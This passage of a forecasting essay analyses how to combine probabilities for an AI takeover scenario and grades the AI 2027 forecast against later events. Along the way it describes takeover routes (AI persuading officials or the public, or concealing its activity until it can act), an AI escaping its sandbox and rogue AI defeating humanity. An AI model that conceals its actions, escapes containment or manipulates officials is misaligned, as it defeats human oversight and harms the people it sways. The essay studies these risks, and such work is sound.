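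Soares then tried the six-premise version and got 69%. He took the drop from 77% as a sign that he too had fallen for the fallacy. But the eight-point drop is small compared with the 72-point gap between him and Carlsmith on the same three premises. Most of their disagreement is about AI and society, especially whether people would stop a dangerous system after it was deployed. Soares doubts that the world would react sensibly to a warning, and cites its response to the coronavirus. Carlsmith thinks a vivid enough disaster could lead to research bans and intense international cooperation.

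On method, Carlsmith answered that some claims do have many parts. The chance that somebody wins the lottery and is then struck by lightning while a shark eats them is tiny, and the person calculating it should multiply the probabilities of the parts. If a hidden factor connects the steps, such as Trump being an unusually good campaigner, Carlsmith would make that factor a premise and estimate it directly, as the shared-cause table does.

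He also got about 5% from both the three-premise and six-premise versions. This is weak evidence that the number of steps didn't determine the answer, because he already knew the first result when he worked out the second, and he admitted that he had got used to thinking in six premises.

Yudkowsky and Soares are right that people often choose poor inputs for the chain rule, but using the rule isn't a fallacy. An estimate with many steps deserves suspicion when its author can't say how assuming the earlier premises changed the later probabilities.

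### When ruin has many routes

Soares also objects that Carlsmith treats catastrophe as the outcome that requires several conditions, when survival may require just as many. He imagines that humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy and the research culture is competent. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions would give a 22.5% chance of survival. These weren't his own estimates. He used them to show that whichever outcome has to meet all the conditions tends to be given a low probability.

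*Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* makes a similar complaint. It favors asking how humanity can reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than how humanity can avoid a catastrophe.

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (writing as So8res, 2022) gives a much longer list of requirements for avoiding ruin. The world has to allow a workable plan and enough time to carry it out, researchers have to solve the technical problem of making AI safe, and the organisation that builds the AI has to recognise a real solution and use it well. Each of these breaks down into several narrower requirements. Ruin is disjunctive in the sense that failing any one of them could be enough to cause it. Soares put the probability of ruin within the lifetimes of people now alive above 90%.

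This argument can exaggerate in the opposite direction. Suppose survival needs three things, each with a 50% chance. If they are independent, the chance of getting all three is 12.5%. But suppose they all depend on whether institutions are competent, and each has a 90% chance if institutions are competent and a 10% chance if they aren't. If both cases are equally likely, the chance of getting all three rises to 36.5%. So8res accepts that survival is likelier than the product of the separate chances. He stays pessimistic because he thinks the common factor is general competence and that humanity has little of it.

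Carlsmith objected that survival might not require everything on such a list, since a less competent research community could still solve an easy problem. The blogger titotal, who later criticized the AI 2027 model, noticed that So8res hadn't stated as a premise that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. The whole argument depends on this premise, because a technical failure leads to ruin only if the AI then defeats humanity.

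### Which conclusions need all four claims

The 2028 story as told needs all four claims, but some of the conclusions that people draw from it need fewer. The invented numbers from before give these probabilities:

| Conclusion | Claims independent | With the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| All four claims are true | 6% | 16% |
| Soon and fast | 20% | 29% |
| Soon and fast, and either persuasive or cheap | 16% | 27% |
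| At least one claim is true | 94% | 85% |

The case for writing emergency laws now may depend only on the second row, because an early and fast takeoff would leave legislators little time whether or not AI is persuasive. The third row would matter if an AI could gain control either by persuading officials or by running so many copies that a country came to depend on them.

The shared cause raises the probabilities in the first three rows and lowers the one in the last. Claims that tend to come true together also tend to fail together, which makes it more likely that none of them is true.

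An AI that failed to persuade anyone might also take power by a route outside the list, such as designing new weapons. In the example with the shared cause, superintelligence is soon, fast and cheap but not persuasive in 7% of futures. If another route to power works in half of those, the chance that superintelligence is soon, fast and cheap and leads to a takeover is 19%, compared with 16% if persuasion is the only route and always works. Adding the full chance that new weapons would work to the 16% would double-count the many futures in which both weapons and persuasion would work.

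A single claim can also come true in several ways. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that AI able to do science and engineering could quickly outperform people through any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability. A forecaster who required all of them would get far too low a probability. But each advantage has to be enough on its own, and even great speed might not be enough for a system with poor judgement.

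### Conditional trees

People find it hard to imagine how their beliefs would change if three uncertain things turned out to be true. The Forecasting Research Institute developed a method that asks about these changes one at a time. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) had experts draw simplified Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with arrows showing which events affect the probability of others.

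The study ran from May 2022 to October 2023 with 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters, according to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024). The final question was whether AI would reduce the human population to below 5,000 before 2100. Because the answer may not be known until then, the researchers looked for earlier events that would change forecasters' answers. Metaculus published the four most informative ones and paired each with the final question, so that forecasters could give the probability of that outcome both if the event happens and if it doesn't.

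In the invented example, the four claims have a 15.8% chance of all being true. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI will be running a whole research department at some company within a year, and thinks the joint probability would rise to 40% if that happens and fall to 9.75% if it doesn't. The weighted average of this pair, 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 9.75%, is 15.8%, so the answers are consistent. If the average were 25%, at least one of the numbers would have to change.

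The pair also shows how useful the question is. On average, the answer would move the forecast by about ten percentage points. Another event might raise the forecast to 60% but have only a 2% chance of happening. Learning whether it happens would move the forecast by less than two points on average, so it is less useful to watch for, even though it sounds more dramatic.

Fully describing how four yes-or-no claims are related takes 15 probabilities. The shared-cause version takes nine, one for the cause and two for each claim. A forecaster who uses a tree is therefore also choosing which connections to leave out, and may leave out one that matters.

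Trees can also help people compare their reasoning. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests taking another person's breakdown of a question and filling in one's own probabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI looked for the questions that would most change each side's forecast. Two people who both give the 2028 story a 10% chance may find that one doubts the date and the other doubts the persuasion, so next year's news could push their forecasts in opposite directions.

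Only some of the answers can ever be checked. If AI isn't running a research department next year, nobody will find out whether 40% was the right forecast for the case where it is.

### A procedure and its warning signs

1. Write down the conclusion, the claims it needs and any other routes to it.
2. Estimate the joint probability directly before splitting it up, and keep the number for comparison.
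3. Put the claims in an order that makes them easy to imagine, usually the order in which they would happen. Estimate each one using only the futures in which all the earlier ones came true.
4. Repeat the estimate in a different order. If the two products are far apart, some of the conditional judgements are wrong.
5. Check that the answer doesn't exceed the probability of any single claim.
6. Add the other routes, counting only futures that the first route missed.
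7. Change the inputs within reasonable limits and report the resulting range.

The clearest warning sign is that every factor in the product equals the probability the forecaster would give that claim alone. Multiplying these numbers is correct if the claims are independent, but the forecaster should be able to explain why they are. In the invented example, the mistake lowers the joint probability from 15.8% to 6%. If some claims made others less likely, the mistake would make the joint probability too high.

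Omitted routes are harder to notice because they don't appear in the calculation. A forecaster can check for them by supposing that the least likely claim is false and asking whether the conclusion still seems possible. If the forecaster can quickly describe how an AI that argues no better than a lawyer might still take control, the product is only a lower bound on the chance of a takeover, though it may still be a good estimate of the chance that all four claims are true.

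Reporting the answer to a decimal place is usually false precision. Lowering each of the four conditional probabilities in the example by ten percentage points gives 8%, and raising them all by ten gives 29%. Errors in the four estimates may not cancel, because someone who is too excited about AI will probably be too high on all of them. "About 15%, plausibly 8% to 30%" describes this forecaster's belief better than "15.8%".

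## Judging which assumptions support or undercut one another

The shared-cause example used invented numbers, so it couldn't show how strongly the real claims affect one another. For each of the six pairs among the four claims, a forecaster needs a mechanism by which one claim makes the other more or less likely, and an observation that would show whether the mechanism operates. Most pairs have links in both directions.

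### Early arrival and fast takeoff

Automated research is the main reason to expect short timelines and a fast takeoff together. If AI does most of the work of improving AI, superintelligence arrives earlier and the last stage of development takes less time.

The evidence that AI research is being automated is stronger than the evidence about how much automation will speed up progress. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but think it less clear how much this will accelerate capabilities. Learning that AI's share of a company's research has doubled should therefore raise confidence in early superintelligence, but only somewhat raise confidence in a fast takeoff. Better evidence for both would be capability scores that rise faster as the automated share grows, at a company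 whose supply of research chips is growing no faster than before.

Whether early arrival goes with a fast or a slow takeoff also depends on what is arriving. In 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano debated Christiano's claim that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world sooner, because systems somewhat weaker than superintelligence would already be transforming the economy. Yudkowsky replied that Christiano was counting backwards from the date of superintelligence, which isn't fixed. Counting forwards from the present, people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large impact later. Counting forwards is right for a claim about the date of superintelligence, and it links early arrival with a fast takeoff. For a claim about the first big economic effects, early arrival could instead go with a slow takeoff.

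Hardware growth weakens the link because companies add chips every year, so a later takeoff starts with more AI researchers. If the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, it will be 39 times as large in 2032 as in 2028. In Davidson and Houlden's growth model, with p = 0.3, 39 times the research labour makes progress start about three times as fast, which would shorten the starting case's nine-month takeoff to three months. But a two-year delay raises the starting pace by a factor of only 1.7, while the model's low and high values for the initial speed-up differ by a factor of 16. Automated research is probably the stronger influence over the few years that matter for the 2028 story.

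### Early arrival and cheap copies

Better algorithms support both short timelines and low running costs, because a method that lets a company train a capable model sooner often also lets it run the model on fewer chips.

A company can also reach a milestone early by spending more on each task. Suppose it could have superintelligence in 2028 only by letting the model reason a hundred times as long as the company would like, making each hour of work cost a hundred times as much. If the price of a given ability falls ninefold a year, the cost takes about two years to come back down. The company would have its first superintelligence in 2028 but couldn't afford a million copies until about 2030, when it may also have six times as many chips.

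Forecasters can tell what is driving progress by tracking what each new record cost. If the best models keep doing harder work at about the same cost per expert-hour, efficiency is driving progress, and an early date for superintelligence makes cheap copies more likely. An early date makes them less likely if the cost jumps with every record. Ord's figures for 2025 models weakly support the second case. With so little evidence, it seems best to treat an early date and cheap copies as nearly independent.

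### Fast takeoff and cheap copies

Fast takeoff and falling running costs have the strongest positive link. A software-driven takeoff must lower the cost of a given amount of work, unless the company uses the whole gain to make each copy smarter.

The two assumptions conflict because both require the same chips. A country or company can use computing power for AI researchers and their experiments, or for AI workers across the economy (Parrack, 2026, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*). In an illustration from Larsen and Dean (2026, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*), a company uses 64% of its computing power to improve capabilities and 19% to serve customers. If it cuts the first share by 70%, to 19%, it can raise the second to 51% and run 2.7 times as many copies for customers.

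These figures aren't measurements, but they suggest that the conflict is small compared with the gains from better software. A tenfold improvement in efficiency would supply far more copies than the reallocation does. Competition for chips probably delays mass deployment by some months rather than preventing it. In a six-month takeoff, however, that delay could last for most of the takeoff, and the company would have its strongest reasons to keep every chip on research.

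Companies are already short of chips for customers. In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because of heavy use of its Astra model (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). OpenAI could presumably have served them by taking chips from research. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish audited figures on how they divide their computing, which would show whether research takes a growing share as progress speeds up.

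### Persuasion, the date and the speed

An early superintelligence would probably come from training on tasks that a computer can check, and persuasion isn't one of them. A superintelligence that arrives in 2028 is therefore more likely to lack superhuman persuasive ability than one that arrives in 2045.

Early arrival also gives people less time to become dependent on AI. A ministry that has used AI advisers for ten years may have few staff left who can do the work without them, so an AI would need less skill to sway its decisions. Both considerations make successful persuasion a little less likely if superintelligence comes soon. Researchers could test whether skill in programming and mathematics carries over to persuasion by running the same persuasion contest with every leading model. If programming and mathematics scores climb while contest results stay flat, it isn't carrying over.

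A fast takeoff has mixed effects on an AI's ability to persuade people. An AI might rewrite its own training code in an afternoon, but learning how people respond to six months of weekly conversations takes six months. It could learn faster by practising on simulated people if they behave enough like real ones, which researchers could check now by comparing results from the two. But a fast takeoff also gives people less time to recognise new forms of manipulation and fewer rival systems of similar ability to consult.

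Past results may be a poor guide if persuasion has a threshold. In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI concealing what it is doing. An AI that can hide 95% of its activity has a reason to wait, while one that can hide all of it may act, so a small gain in ability produces a sudden change in behaviour. This is a fair warning against extrapolating from weak early effects, but it is compatible with almost any evidence, so it does little to justify assigning a high probability to superhuman persuasion. Overall, a fast takeoff shouldn't change that probability by much.

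### Persuasion and cheap copies

The assumptions that AI will be cheap to run and that it will be persuasive support each other if the AI has to persuade the public, because cheap copies let it hold millions of conversations. The link is much weaker if it only has to persuade officials.

Suppose each copy keeps a million tokens of context about the person it talks to. The earlier figure for Kimi K2.6 was 370 such conversations per 72-chip rack. At that rate, simultaneous conversations with 10,000 directors and officials would take 27 racks, or about 2,000 chips, and with 100 million adults, more than 19 million chips. Even if superintelligence needed a hundred times as much hardware per conversation, a large AI company could probably afford enough chips to talk to the directors and officials, but not to the public.

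Low running costs can also work against a persuasive system, because they make rival systems cheaper to consult. Experimenters could test how much cheap computing helps persuasion by varying how much reasoning and memory the system uses in each conversation. If a hundredfold increase barely makes the system more persuasive, running cost affects only how many people it reaches.

### Modelling a slowdown

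Visible danger may lead companies or governments to slow AI development, which would affect all six pairs of assumptions. Christiano expected in 2018 that by the time incredibly powerful AI emerged, crazy things would already be happening and people would probably be alarmed. Yudkowsky doubted that alarm would change much, citing how governments had handled Covid.

Events in 2026 partly support both. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment for testing it. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company later said the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. But the pause lasted only a few weeks. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* adds that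 OpenAI then released Astra although safety testers had said they couldn't tell whether it was safe.

Rapid progress can provoke a slowdown without an accident, which weakens the link between early arrival and fast takeoff. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the pretraining of its next model, which is the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. In September he had given the faster progress since about the summer as a reason to slow down, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026).

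Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, ran a six-week delay through the AI Futures Project's model and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. He thinks this is slightly too low, but a forecaster who moved every date back by the full six weeks would still overstate the modelled effect at least 14-fold.

The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay and can use what they discover when training starts. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) calls this accumulation of unused improvements "algorithmic overhang" and gives it as a reason not to delay training.

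Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated how much such waits would delay a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same project's takeoff model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

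| Wait before research use | Delay to SAR | Delay to TED-AI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

These estimates assume that companies continue the waits throughout takeoff. The delay to superintelligence is longer than the wait itself, presumably because each late model also delays the models it would have helped to build. Researchers limit the delay by continuing to use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The similarity between Lifland's results and those of Gould and Bostock is weak confirmation, because both depend on the AI Futures Project's modelling.

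Restricting computing power has a larger effect. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping the share of computing power used for capabilities research at 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) argues that a cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more long-term benefits.

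To model a response, a forecaster has to specify what triggers it, which work stops, which work continues, and for how long. As an invented example, suppose SAR has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down. The forecaster gives a 50% chance to no further action, 30% to two-week waits at every leading company, and 20% to a cap that delays work by a year. If the chance of SAR in those cases is 60%, 57% and 5% respectively, the overall chance is 48%. Nearly all of the reduction comes from the cap, so the forecaster should spend more time studying the politics of caps than announcements of short delays.

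A forecast also depends on whether a company really slows down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. Anthropic's share prospectus had mentioned a delay of more than a month in October, so there probably was some delay. A longer voluntary halt seems unlikely for now, because Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

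Rivals matter more as the delay gets longer. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. An American slowdown would therefore slow them too, though not necessarily by as much. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point and adds that Chinese companies would have less valuable models and algorithms to steal. A forecast that assumes an American slowdown should push back China's date as well as America's.

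A slowdown can make other assumptions more likely to hold. If companies keep buying chips during a one-year delay, takeoff starts with about 2.5 times as many, which raises its initial pace by roughly a third in the growth model. Under a research cap, some of those chips would run extra copies of AI systems for customers. The slowdown could therefore postpone superintelligence and make people more dependent on AI before it arrives.

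### Consistency checks in scenario work

Scenario writers have a method for removing combinations of assumptions that don't fit together. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) used it for a set of AI scenarios completed in April 2025. Its team listed 25 parameters that could change important decisions and kept nine that were as causally independent as possible. The nine include automated AI research, a method for reliably aligning very capable systems, a clear front-runner among developers, and a binding international safety agreement.

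Each of the nine assumptions is either true or false, giving 2⁹, or 512, combinations. Instead of reading all 512, CFG's team looked for pairs and triplets of values that conflicted. Excluding one pair removes 128 combinations, and the four exclusions that CFG describes reduce the total to 210. The team then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten stories and asked outside experts to criticise them.

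The four exclusions show how easily the method can go wrong:

- CFG excluded an American–Chinese arms race without automated AI research as unrealistic. But governments might start a race because they expect automation, before anyone achieves it.
- It excluded futures with neither automated research nor a reliable alignment method, because alignment matters less in them. Yet the world in December 2026 is probably one of these, since CFG's threshold for automated research is a threefold speed-up.
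- It meant to exclude powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download, without large-scale misuse. The values it lists describe failed safeguards, which is the case that it wanted to keep.
- It excluded a developer at least a year ahead of all competitors, together with an American lead over China of less than a year and no international agreement. By CFG's definitions this is contradictory if the front-runner is American, but not if it is Chinese. CFG's explanation also reverses its own definition of a narrow lead.

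CFG called the third combination plausible but left it out because misuse is more relevant to policymakers. That is reasonable for CFG, which chose not to give its scenarios probabilities. A forecaster's probabilities must add up to 100% across all possible futures, including uninteresting ones. Forecasters should therefore remove only contradictory combinations and give unlikely ones a low probability.

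People's behavior in a scenario must also fit its other assumptions. If takeoff lasts years and AI systems misbehave openly, there has to be a reason companies keep deploying them. Competition might be strong, or quick fixes might work well enough to restore confidence until the systems become too capable for them. A takeoff of a few weeks needs no such reason, because people have no time to react, but the AI must then gain power from a much weaker starting position.

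### Which combinations fit together

The table applies these checks to the most informative combinations. "Soon" means by the end of 2030, and takeoff is the time from SAR to superintelligence.

| Combination | Verdict | Reason or extra condition |
|---|---|---|
| Soon, fast and cheap, but not persuasive | Coherent | Better software explains all three, and persuasion is harder to train |
| Soon, fast and persuasive, but costly | Coherent for officials | A few thousand copies may be enough |
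| The same, but persuading the whole public | Strained | The company would have too few copies |
| Soon, fast, persuasive and cheap | Needs a condition | AI learns persuasion without long trials on people, and no strict research cap takes effect |
| Soon, with a takeoff of over three years | Needs a condition | SAR arrives before the end of 2027 |
| Fast through software alone, but a given ability never gets cheaper | Strained | Better software should reduce the cost of work the AI can already do |
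| Late, fast and cheap | Coherent | Many chips are already in place when research is automated |
| Late and slow, ending in loss of control | Needs a condition | People keep deploying AI despite warnings, or notice none |

The 2028 story belongs in the fourth row, whose condition is demanding but not absurd. The second row requires less and leads to much the same ending. If the AI concentrates on the board and the ministry, the story works almost as well without the million copies.

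We can also use these verdicts to adjust the earlier estimates. If superintelligence arrives soon and takeoff is fast, the 65% for running cost should probably rise to about 75%, because software must be improving quickly. The 60% for AI being clearly better than the best humans at persuasion in several settings should probably fall to between 50% and 55%. Both adjustments are judgements, and a good experiment on whether persuasive skill grows with skill at checkable tasks could easily outweigh the second.

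## Checking a combined forecast against events: AI 2027

The 2028 story is an invented illustration, but forecasters have published one much like it. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project released *AI 2027* (2025), a five-author scenario that follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, from clumsy AI assistants to superintelligence. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. It includes enough dates and figures for readers to compare its first twenty months with what happened.

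### The scenario's four assumptions

| Assumption | What the scenario gives |
|---|---|
| Arrival | Superhuman coder in March 2027, superintelligence in December 2027 |
| Takeoff | Nine months from one to the other |
| Persuasion | No separate date |
| Running copies | 200,000 in March 2027, about a million at the end of the year |

OpenBrain reaches that point by using AI to speed up its own research. In early 2026, its algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI, and in January 2027 they improve three times as fast. Algorithms account for about half of AI progress in the scenario, so overall progress speeds up less.

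AI 2027 does not forecast persuasion separately. Its definition of superintelligence covers every cognitive task, so its forecast of superintelligence by December 2027 includes superhuman persuasion.

Knowt's study notes, *AI 2027*, list 200,000 running copies in March and 300,000 in September. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain such numbers in *Takeoff Forecast*, the scenario's supplement on takeoff. They expected OpenBrain to have about 10 million H100-equivalents in 2027 and to use 5% of them to run 200,000 AI researchers at about 400 tokens a second each. That is 160 tokens a second for each H100-equivalent used, roughly what the basic running-cost formula gives for a model with a trillion active parameters.

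### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

The supplement starts from a superhuman coder, which matches the company's best programmer at the coding part of AI research. It works 30 times as fast, and the company can run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers. The next milestone is a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which has the same advantages in all of AI research. The one after that is a superintelligent AI researcher, which is vastly better than the best human at AI research but not necessarily at anything else.

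For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long human researchers would need without AI help or additional computing power. They then shortened that time according to how much AI speeds up the work.

| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Median forecast (80% interval) | Speed-up of software progress | Human-only time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | Assumed | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none |
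| SAR | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 250 | 95 years |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | 2,000 | |

The speed-up grows during each step. If it rises at a steady percentage rate from 25 times to 250 times as the work proceeds, 19 years of human research would take about three and a half months. By the same calculation, the next 95 years of research would take less than two months.

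The 19 years come from a guess about an earlier step. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that about ten years' worth of research would produce an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and that humans would need another five years to reach a SAR. Cumulative research would therefore grow by a factor of 1.5, from 10 years to 15. The gap from a SAR to a superintelligent researcher is twice as large by definition, so cumulative research must grow by that factor twice more, from 15 years to about 34 (15 × 1.5²), which takes 19 more years. But they thought the five years could be anything from one to 25, and the same calculation gives about 2 years at the low end and nearly 400 at the high end.

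The speed-ups are just as uncertain. For a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), one method gave 417x and two others gave 26x and 24x. Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected 417x because it felt too high, and settled on 25x. Yet for the superhuman coder, they had used a method similar to the one they rejected, rounding its result of 5.8x to 5x. The two methods they trusted more for the SAR relied on small surveys, one of which had eight respondents whom they knew personally.

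The scenario is also a little faster than its own supplement, whose median date for superintelligence is four months later.

### What the authors expected

When *AI 2027* came out, several of its authors considered 2027 close to the most likely year for AGI, but their medians were later. Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario to make it more readable, called it roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, meaning there was about a one-in-five chance of faster progress.

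The AI Futures Project described the pace of the takeoff during 2027 as roughly its median guess, but thought the takeoff could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland both expected events to run somewhat slower than *AI 2027*, so a slower pace counts against the scenario only if readers take it for a median forecast. In the scenario, AI beats humans at everything about 32 months after publication. If that happened in mid-2028, near Kokotajlo's median, events would have moved at about 80% of the scenario's pace. Lifland's median implies a little over 40%.

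### The February 2026 grades

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) converts each quantitative prediction into a pace. If something the scenario expected to take six months took twelve, its pace is 50%. The average pace was about 65%.

| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
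| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date of a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The grade for time horizons depends on which curve the group uses. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical fast trajectory from the group's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the group's published curve, which contained an error. Computing power grew mostly as predicted, although the group thought that nobody had done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's. AI's contribution to software research was well behind the forecast.

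At 65% of the scenario's pace, takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expected growth in training compute and staff to slow, so it adjusted this range to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The 65% depends on how the group took the average. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the group averaged within categories first, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Before the adjustment for slower growth, a pace of 84% would end takeoff in mid-2028 and a pace of 58% around the end of 2029. Keeping computing power from dominating the average is reasonable, but the choice of method should be reported alongside the headline figure because it moves the date by a year and a half.

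An earlier and more favorable outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found that the predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September. Events had taken six months to cover five months of the scenario, about 83% of the predicted pace, though by the check's own account these were the easiest predictions to verify.

### What the average hides

The blog Second Thoughts objected that the most important measure was furthest behind the forecast. The scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, and the group itself estimated that this speed-up was advancing at only 17% of the predicted pace. The average looked better because it also included benchmark scores and data centre construction, which are weaker evidence of what AI can do in real work.

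Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that most of the shortfall came from a corrected starting point. They wrote *AI 2027* before METR published its first developer trial, in which AI made programmers slower, and they overestimated how much AI was already helping. Suppose the scenario predicted that AI's contribution would rise from 1.2 to 1.4 over a period, and it actually rose from 1.03 to 1.23. The increase is as large as predicted, but measuring from the scenario's starting point of 1.2 counts only 0.03 of it, or 15%. The AI Futures Project (2026) has called the grade arguably too harsh for this reason.

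The reply explains the 17%, but a lower starting point means AI has further to go, so the milestone still comes later than in the scenario. The group's point about revenue was stronger, because revenue was already slightly ahead of the scenario in the February grades and then moved further ahead.

In August, Lifland and colleagues raised their estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%. Part of the increase may come from their decision to drop the predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, including the SWE-bench miss. Some of the newly graded predictions clearly failed. In the scenario, China's government begins merging its AI projects in mid-2026, and nothing like that seems to have happened. The largest numerical error was about how much the public cares about AI. The group wondered whether it had chosen a poor survey question, since AI does seem more prominent than a year ago. That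 may be true, but forecasters rarely check for such flaws in the questions they got right.

### Later, then earlier

The group has revised its dates four times in the past year. These are some of its medians, with each milestone kept separate:

| Milestone and forecaster | December 2025–January 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder, Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | |
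| Automated Coder, Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | |
| SAR, Kokotajlo | 2031 | | End of 2028 | 2027 |
| SAR, Lifland | | | About 2030 | 2027 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI, Kokotajlo | December 2030 | About mid-2029 | | |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI, Lifland | January 2035 | About mid-2033 | | |

The December revision, which came six months after titotal's criticism of the original model, was mostly due to corrections to the model. With Lifland's median settings, the forecast date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of those five years to a smaller modeled effect of AI on research before coding is fully automated. The old model had also included an unintended assumption that software progress never gets harder. Slower growth in chips and staff added about a year, and the need for chips to run experiments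 added about another. Only about seven months came from time horizons having grown more slowly than expected.

In April the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier because coding agents had improved faster than it expected. It also pointed out that, at 65% of the scenario's pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in 2028. The August forecasts moved a little earlier again, but they began to assume explicitly that nobody slows development down, so they aren't strictly comparable with April's. The model also began to include the time needed to retrain AI with each improvement, which made its predicted takeoff somewhat slower.

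By November, METR's report had brought the SAR dates into 2027. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* records that Lifland's date had moved by about three years. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's effect on the pace of progress was now five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In February, AI's effect on research had been the scenario's worst result.

Being five months ahead of the scenario in November 2026 means matching its April 2027, by which time it has a superhuman coder. But Anthropic's staff told METR that AI still helps mainly by assisting people. Either less capable AI speeds up research more than the scenario assumed, or the estimate of the acceleration is too high.

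### Why August gave it under 4%

Kokotajlo's inputs explain why even his version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, gave such a low probability of a speed-up of 1.7 in November. His median for coding uplift was 2, and he expected the part above 1 to double every five months, which gives about 2.5 three months later, in mid-November. By Cotra's arithmetic, a speed-up of 1.7 requires all research labour, not just coding, to be at least four times as productive, so a forecast that started from 2 could hardly reach it in that time.

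The forecast was therefore wrong mainly about conditions at the time it was made. Anthropic's staff had estimated an uplift of 4 in an April survey, but METR's trial with developers had found at most 1.2. Kokotajlo chose a value in between, which was sensible because people in METR's first trial had badly overestimated their gains. The model's data on chips and staff also dated from December. Halstead had warned in August that they didn't properly reflect rumours of unused improvements in pretraining, which could make progress in 2026 faster than the trend.

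Lifland and colleagues have tested several explanations and reached no firm conclusion. The December repairs are an obvious possible cause, because they reduced the model's estimate of how much AI affects research before full automation, and the surprise was in that effect. But the errors they corrected were real, and correcting one error can make a forecast worse if another had been cancelling it out.

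One surprise of this size doesn't prove that a forecaster is badly calibrated. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives 20 independent events a 4% chance each has a 56% chance of seeing at least one happen. The 1.7 is also an estimate. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's total speed-up were only 1.3, and if AI caused 80% of that, AI's contribution would be about 1.24.

Still, this was one of the model's central quantities, and the outcome was even less likely in the other two forecasters' versions. Someone who had given it a 20% chance would now be favoured by more than five to one. In August, Kokotajlo had also made his forecast for an Automated Coder slightly more confident than the model's because three methods agreed on the date, but the same people had chosen the inputs for all three. Since April 2025, the group has found one model too fast and its successor too slow. Errors in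 both directions suggest that the ranges are too narrow more than they suggest a general bias towards early or late dates.

### How to keep score

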